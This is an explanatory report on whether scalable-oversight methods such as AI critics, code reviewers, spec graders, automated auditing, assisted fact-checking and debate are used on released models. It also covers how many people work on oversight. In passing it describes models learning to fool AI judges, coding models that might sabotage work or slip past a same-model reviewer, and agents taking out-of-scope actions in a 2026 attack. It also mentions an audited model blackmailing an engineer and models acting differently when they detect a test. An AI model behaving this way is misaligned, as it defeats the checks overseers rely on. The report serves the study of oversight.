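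## Are the methods used to train and check released models?

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it said it was folding the work into its wider research. If labs have absorbed scalable oversight into ordinary model development, its methods should by now help train or check the models they release. Published accounts seem to disagree on whether they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case. But in a November 2025 talk on scalable oversight "in practice", *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz (2025) of OpenAI described an AI tool that already reviewed every change to the company's internal code.

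The disagreement is largely about what counts as scalable oversight. An AI tool can save labour on work that people could check themselves if they had the time, or it can make a weaker judge reliable about a stronger system. Only the second would have solved the Superalignment team's problem. A higher score for the human checker does not show which kind of help a tool gives. Suppose a person judges 75% of claims correctly and an AI assistant judges 90% correctly. If the person copies the assistant, their score rises to 90%, but they now miss all of the assistant's mistakes. Better evidence is whether people with help catch the stronger system's mistakes.

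### From AI critics to code review

To train CriticGPT, the critic OpenAI described in 2024, McAleese and colleagues needed code with known bugs, because raters often cannot tell whether a criticism of unfamiliar code is right. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could try each bug on an existing critic, and the researchers asked for bugs it missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors, who knew what a good critique should mention, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

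On the planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to those of paid reviewers more than 80% of the time. Another experiment was more informative about faults that people miss. The researchers ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

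Critics therefore pass the test in part, because they helped people recognise faults in an AI's work that other people had overlooked. But their purpose was to help train better models, and McAleese and colleagues never tested whether they did. That would have required collecting ratings with and without the critic and training a model on each set, which was too expensive. They also warned that a critic could remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent new ones. Burns and colleagues had found that strong models readily learn errors that follow a pattern, so a critic's consistent mistakes might do more damage in training than the scattered mistakes of tired people.

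Trębacz, who helped build CriticGPT, later worked on OpenAI's code reviewer. In a blog post, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can read a project's entire code and run it, whereas most earlier tools were given only the changed lines. OpenAI trained it as part of two released models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

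The developers wanted the reviewer to comment only when a comment was worth an engineer's time, which amounts to maximising:

$$p \times S - V - (1 - p) \times F$$

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the effort it would save, *V* is the effort of checking it and *F* is the damage a false alarm does. Suppose a bug would take two hours to repair later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the comment is 80% likely to be correct, it is worth 96 − 15 − 2, or 79 minutes. If it is 10% likely to be correct, it is worth 12 − 15 − 9, or minus 12 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs as a result. This is sensible in a product that engineers can switch off, but a company worried that its coding model might sabotage its work would want to see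 the doubtful comments too.

This tool mostly saves labour. Trębacz defined the problem as keeping people's ability to verify code growing as fast as AI's ability to produce it, which is a shortage of attention. The reviewer sometimes seems to do more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the podcast behind Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* that it raised problems some of the company's best reviewers would have needed hours to find. Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment she thought was wrong before discovering that it was right. Critics are meant to help in this way, by replacing a long search for a fault with a shorter check of one claim.

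It is unknown whether OpenAI's AI code reviewer makes people reliable judges of code they could not have judged even with more time, and OpenAI has no good way to measure this. The experienced engineers it hired to grade the reviewer's comments found it hard to say which were correct, since they did not maintain the code. OpenAI instead relies on how often code authors act on a comment, which counts useful comments but not the bugs that both the reviewer and the author missed. A controlled test measured how many bugs the reviewer could find, but it used only bugs that people had already confirmed.

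The reviewer also uses the same underlying model as the code writer, so the two may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues compare the reviewer's performance on AI-written and human-written changes to see whether the writer is learning to get past it. Code authors acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and on 53% for changes written by people. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking time, its detection of known bugs fell faster in AI-written code than in human-written code. They conclude that oversight has not weakened meaningfully so far, but say there is no clean direct measurement. They also call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

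OpenAI also uses automated checks to train its coding models. A false alarm does little harm during training, so these checkers aim to catch as many mistakes as possible rather than to avoid false alarms, and the company can tell them more about the task than a reviewer would know. This use of AI to judge AI in making a released product supports the claim that OpenAI absorbed some of the critic research, though the post contains no evidence about code that people could not have checked.

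### Grading against a written document

AI judges are most widely used to train a model's general behaviour. Pachocki described the process in the essay that called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's main bet for testing alignment. During reinforcement learning, another AI usually assesses whether the model's actions agree with a preference model or with a written "spec" or "constitution" that sets out how the model should behave. The model receives more reward when they do. Pachocki calls this a core part of how developers make modern AI assistants.

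People still write the document and train and test the graders, but they no longer read most of the behaviour the graders score. The method is scalable in that it covers far more conversations than people could. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of human raters discussed below, counts Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, among approaches to amplified oversight.

Pachocki finds the method very effective in the average case but brittle. Its success depends on whether training covered enough situations and whether the model applies the lesson to new ones. His example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents kept to a boundary against social engineering (tricking people into giving them access), but took other actions that were plainly out of scope and went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

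Graders can also fail in situations they do score. In debate experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores, with no critic, learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it.

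The research tested a smaller judge on marking difficult mathematics, which is harder than deciding whether a chatbot insulted somebody. A company can also choose a grader stronger than the model in training, or fix the grader after noticing that the model has tricked it. AI grading saves a lot of labour when people would recognise the conduct as good or bad. It fails when a weaker judge must supervise a stronger system, because a written rule does not enable the grader to see that a clever action breaks it.

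### Models that audit other models

Automated auditing checks a model's behaviour by staging situations in which it might misbehave. Anthropic's tool for this, Petri, starts from short written instructions, for example to see what the model does as a shopping assistant on the dark web. An auditor model then plays everyone else in the scene. According to Anthropic, it can send messages, invent tools for the model to use, make up their results, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model scores each finished transcript on scales from 0 to 1, so researchers can concentrate on the most interesting ones.

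Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and Google DeepMind built its own tool, Gram, on top of it. The method is clearly part of ordinary model development. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing "the best alignment metric we have to date", though very imperfect, and says it has guided Anthropic's work on fixing bad behaviour. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.5 and about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

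But auditing is part of what Leike called alignment "on easy mode", since it relies on people being able to understand the transcripts. Someone who reads a transcript in which Claude blackmails an engineer can tell that it has misbehaved. Petri saves researchers from building each scenario by hand and reading thousands of conversations, but it does not pass the stricter test. Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind take a similar view, calling automated auditing very tractable but saying it is unclear whether it matters for existential safety. An evaluation that a deceptive model could not defeat would matter a great deal, but they think one would be very hard to build.

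A more capable model may also notice that it is being tested, and then the audit no longer shows how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new ones. Dish, an add-on to the third version, runs the audit with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. After removing that data, the company found the model less suspicious and better behaved. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a minor part of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

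Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it took the scenario as a test of strategic skill. An audit can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The effect may be small today, but people can notice it growing only by looking inside the model or reading its reasoning.

### Fact-checkers with AI help

Google DeepMind has directly tested whether AI help lets people correct a system that is better than they are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had high-quality raters establish which of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without help.

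The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain is small because people got only about 30 more sentences right, out of 1,918.

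The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people rating the difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy significantly. On sentences where the fact-checker was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, people did about as well as without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when it was right, but also led people to trust it too much, so they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

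When people got evidence-only help on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, better than either people or the AI managed alone. This is the clearest pass of the test, although the margin is narrow and the task was not beyond people, since human raters had supplied the correct labels. The benefit did not last. In a later round, raters from the same pool had practised and scored 82.7% without help. Evidence no longer made a difference, and raters shown the verdict and confidence alongside everything else were less accurate than those who got no help. Jain and colleagues call this kind of cooperation a moving target. They say their findings could improve tests of factual accuracy in language models, but do not report that Google trains or checks Gemini this way.

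*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found the same danger in other kinds of oversight. Its lead author also co-led the Google DeepMind study. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks that included spotting lies by a model and unsafe plans by an agent. Unaided groups of three were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 78%.

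The researchers tried two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. Gemini split a question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, leaving people to answer the rest and review the result.

| Help | All items, without and with help | Items the AI got wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% and 61.7% | 36.7% and 20.6% |
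| Question split up by Gemini | 62.5% and 64.5% | 36.2% and 21.8% |

Gemini's help modestly improved people's overall accuracy, but on the items Gemini got wrong, people with its help corrected far fewer mistakes than people without it. In one set of questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, which left people little to work out for themselves. In a test about lying models, some people with Sonnet's help picked from a list of answers. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time.

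Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference. On some questions, the models had also searched the web when answering alone but not when helping people. Automatic methods for choosing between the human and the AI answer fared little better. Across 260 combinations, even the best rule in each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. If people in a training pipeline repeated the AI's mistakes in this way, their approval would reward those mistakes, and the human check would create a false sense of security.

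### Has debate trained a released model?

Searches of arXiv, the web and news on 6 December 2026 found no report of any lab using debate to train a released model. A lab could have done so without reporting it, since Google DeepMind did not publish its debate experiments until August. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) notes that most public experiments use debate to help a judge reach a verdict and few use it as a training reward. The closest public trial of a scalable oversight method on a commercial model is Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, which found no significant gain.

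OpenAI has also tried training a strong model to make its work easier for a weaker one to check. In experiments on primary school mathematics, reported by The Decoder, one model wrote solutions and another tried to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. A model trained only to be correct wrote accurate solutions that were hard to follow, and human evaluators made nearly twice as many errors assessing them as they did assessing solutions from the two-model method. The method would pass the test if this result held for harder work, but the evaluators could have solved these problems themselves.

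Newer results suggest that debate might be ready for wider use once judges are capable enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that debate helped weaker judges on code, logic and mathematics, but only above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 improved when judging Opus 4.6, while a small Qwen model judging a much larger one did not. Judges that failed tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

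A human judge might easily meet that standard on arithmetic but not on a subject they do not know. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for raters, including a simple form of debate in which raters saw two full AI analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did no better than people without help, whether the fact-checker's verdict was right or wrong. The researchers think the raters may have ignored the arguments.

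## How many people work on scalable oversight?

Debate and weak-to-strong training are still mostly at the research stage, so their progress depends a good deal on how many people work on them. No frontier lab publishes that number. Published figures cover related groups, such as a company's whole long-term safety staff or every technical safety researcher in the world, and most are estimates by outsiders or former employees.

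### The public counts

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company closed it in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, gave a wider estimate. He said that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He presumably got the later number from former colleagues, since he had already left. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. In the statement Goldman quotes, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no figure.

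In August 2024 Shah and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's group had also grown over the same months, by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Its size had therefore nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). If it had 30 to 50 people by then, as a co-author said, it had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. The growth rates are more reliable than the headcounts, because the co-author used one fixed definition of the group to calculate them and expected other definitions to give similar rates.

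An independent count from September 2025 put the whole technical AI safety field at about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 300 in 2022. The fitted growth rate was 21% a year, which doubles the field in a little under four years. The count relied largely on staff information from organisations' websites.

Arb Research's annual review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates staff by research agenda instead. It gives 2 to 20 FTEs for weak-to-strong generalisation and more than 500 "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", the ordinary work of adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output.

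| Date | Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team at closure | About 25 | Press reports |
| Earlier in 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30 | Goldman |
| August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 16 | Goldman |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff | 30 to 50 | A co-author of Shah and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Technical safety staff at Anthropic | 40 | Independent field count |
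| September 2025 | Technical safety staff at Google DeepMind | 30 | Independent field count |
| September 2025 | Technical safety staff at OpenAI | 15 | Independent field count |
| September 2025 | Technical safety staff at UK AISI | 50 | Independent field count |
| September 2025 | Technical AI safety worldwide | About 620 | Independent field count |
| 2025 | Weak-to-strong generalisation worldwide | 2 to 20 | Arb Research |
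| 2025 | Iterative alignment worldwide | More than 500 | Arb Research |
| By 2026 | All technical staff at UK AISI | More than 100 | UK AISI |

None of these figures is a count of people working on scalable oversight. The weak-to-strong row comes closest, but it leaves out debate and critics. The only 2026 figure, from UK AISI, is much broader.

### Why the counts do not add up

The estimates for iterative alignment and for the whole field must define safety work differently. If more than 500 people do iterative alignment, mostly on the teams that finish training commercial models, they would make up four-fifths of a field of 620 and leave few people for interpretability, model testing and everything else. The field estimate evidently excludes most of them, since it includes only 15 people at OpenAI. The size of the field therefore changes by hundreds depending on whether running RLHF on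 a chatbot counts as safety work. The same question applies to staff who build the AI graders that score a model against a written specification, which some researchers count as scalable oversight.

Comparisons over time are unreliable for the same reason. The top of Google DeepMind's range for 2024 is 50 and the field count's figure for 2025 is 30, but neither source supports the conclusion that the company cut its safety staff by 40%. The two figures come from different people who defined safety staff differently.

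The field count is also a poor guide to any single topic, because it puts each organisation into one category. It lists Anthropic under interpretability and OpenAI under the safety of language models, while scalable oversight is in a miscellaneous group with jailbreaks and several other subjects. An Anthropic researcher working on debate is therefore counted as an interpretability researcher. The count also includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, but undercounting is probably a larger error. An academic in technical safety objected that the count misses people who do such work at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety groups, and the person who made the count agreed.

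Many researchers also divide their time. Korbak and colleagues report that Korbak, besides his main research at OpenAI, helped write the company's safety strategy and was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also studied the science of misalignment and took part in the same investigation. A headcount by topic would either count each of them several times or assign each to a single topic. A full-time-equivalent count would avoid this only if someone inside the company tracked how they split their hours.

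People also move between topics from year to year. The review lists Joshua Engels, first author of a 2025 paper on how oversight scales, under weak-to-strong generalisation. Its entry on Google DeepMind lists him as an author of two interpretability papers.

Closing a team also makes it harder to count the people still doing its work. OpenAI's Superalignment team went from 25 people to zero in a day, but Kokotajlo, who counted a slightly larger group, found that just over half were still at the company three months later. He said that some of them had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI in 2025, although it did list a team called Safety Oversight. It spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so it could not say how much of the old programme continued under other names. In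 July 2026 OpenAI merged safety into research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*), which made it even harder to tell safety staff from other researchers.

A rough guess for Google DeepMind is ten to fifteen people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety teams, including amplified oversight. If 30 to 50 people were spread evenly across the seven, amplified oversight would have four to seven. The real number was probably higher, since the group had said it would concentrate most on debate. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it combines a 2024 headcount with a 2025 list of teams. Still, it suggests that the lab with the most published work on debate has had something like a dozen people on amplified oversight rather than a hundred.

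### As a share of the company

According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 in February. The 25 people on Superalignment would have been 3.2% of the late-2023 total. Their share in May 2024 was probably lower, because OpenAI was still hiring quickly.

Anthropic had 300 employees when Pasricha wrote, and two years later Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* put the number at 3,000. The 40 technical safety staff in the field count would be 1.3% of 3,000. I expect 40 is too low, given how much safety research Anthropic publishes, but even 120 people would be only 4%.

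As with OpenAI's compute pledge, a team's share shrinks as the company grows, even if nobody leaves. This may not harm the research, since a proof about debate is no harder to write at a larger company. A falling share is more informative about the company's priorities, but for that purpose it would be better measured against the number of researchers and research engineers than against total staff. Neither source gives that number.

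### Does headcount still measure effort?

The counts above weight researchers in 2023 and 2026 equally, although those in 2026 have far better AI tools. *Alignment is not solved* reports a rare attempt to measure the difference, a late-2025 poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

If a manager with 20 people would give up as many as five to keep the tools, then 15 people with the tools are worth as much as 20 without them, so the tools make each person a third more productive (20/15 = 1.33). A manager who would give up only two puts the gain at 11%. The technical safety field was growing by about 21% a year, so on these answers the tools were worth between six and eighteen months of hiring.

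The calculation assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. If the team is short of chips rather than people, losing five researchers reduces output by less. If output grows with the square root of staff, losing a quarter of the team reduces output by only 13%, and the manager's answer implies a gain of only 15%. Managers might also have been imagining the loss of their weakest people. Leike does not report how many managers answered, and they work for a company that sells the tools.

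The poll did ask the right sort of question, though. Asking managers what they would trade for the tools discounts work that AI speeds up but that adds little value, because managers wouldn't give up a colleague for it. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tried to separate gains in value from gains in speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have worked forty times faster than by hand, but the gain in value is small if they would never have spent a week building one. Anthropic found a good deal of such work in a study of how its own staff use Claude. Small fixes that people said they would normally put off made up 8.6% of coding tasks, and the alignment and safety teams used Claude to build visual displays of their data.

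Taken at face value, the poll means that headcount was still a tolerable measure at the end of 2025, since an error of 11 to 33% is smaller than the disagreement over where Google DeepMind's safety teams begin and end. But the answers are a year old, and by August 2026 OpenAI's agents were working longer hours than its research staff. Headcounts leave out that work, as well as the 20 working weeks that Anthropic's agents put into their weak-to-strong project. These hours can't simply be added to the staff total, because an agent's hour is not worth a researcher's hour on every task.

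Which tasks agents can take over matters more than the average gain. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), David Africa draws partly on evidence from inside UK AISI. He argues that the bottleneck in alignment research is now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter, rather than carrying out well-specified experiments. He expected AI to do nearly all of these experiments within six to twelve months of March. In forming and choosing questions, he expected AI to help as a sparring partner, perhaps doubling a researcher's output, with no larger jump within 18 months. He concludes that the field should stop paying for people to carry out experiments and pay for senior researchers with good judgement. His timetable may well prove too cautious, and he lists ways automation could arrive suddenly.

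If he is right, a team's headcount leaves out what matters most about it. Suppose 15 people on a team of 20 run experiments and the other five decide which to run. With capable agents, the team could lose most of the 15 and keep its output, but losing the five could stop its work, even though headcount would fall by only a quarter. OpenAI's losses in 2024 were closer to the second case. Kokotajlo's estimate amounts to 14 departures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has twelve authors, and at least five of them (Burns, Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Leike and Sutskever) had left by then.

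Scalable oversight may also gain less from agents than other safety research does. Africa says, for example, that Google DeepMind's debate project moved slowly despite having a very strong team with access to automation. The team ran into unforeseen obstacles, such as panels of AI judges that tended to make the same mistakes, and it lacked good benchmarks to optimise against. He also reports, second-hand, that the company had trouble filling posts for theoretical research. Unfilled posts complicate the counts because a lab can fund oversight work that nobody is doing. He understood that Anthropic's scalable oversight team was working on reinforcement learning for hard-to-judge tasks, not on theory.

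### What a lab could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be a short list of the number of FTEs working on each of a few named methods (debate and critics, weak-to-strong training, monitoring) on the same date every year. The lab would need to restate the previous year's figure whenever it changed a definition, because otherwise a reorganisation could be mistaken for growth. Monitoring needs its own figure because a combined total might not show a move away from debate.

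A lab that considers its staff totals sensitive could publish growth rates based on a fixed definition of who is counted, as Google DeepMind did in 2024. Those two percentages were better evidence of the direction of DeepMind's safety work than any absolute number in the table. A lab could also report how many senior researchers had joined and left, and how many posts were vacant.

Staff figures would have to come with the compute and agent-hours spent on the same projects. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a team that shrank from 20 people to 15 had lost a quarter of its effort or replaced five people with several hundred agents.

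Existing rules are unlikely to make companies publish these figures. American securities rules require a company to disclose its total number of employees if that matters to investors, but not a breakdown by research topic. Anthropic, which applied in October to sell shares to the public, could add one voluntarily. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. The number of people working on oversight would help investors see how it balances the two.

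Labs could also report a figure specific to scalable oversight, the number of hours people spend reading and judging research done by AI agents. If a lab reported 100,000 agent-hours of alignment research and 500 hours of human checking, outsiders could calculate that people spent an average of 18 seconds checking each hour of the agents' work.
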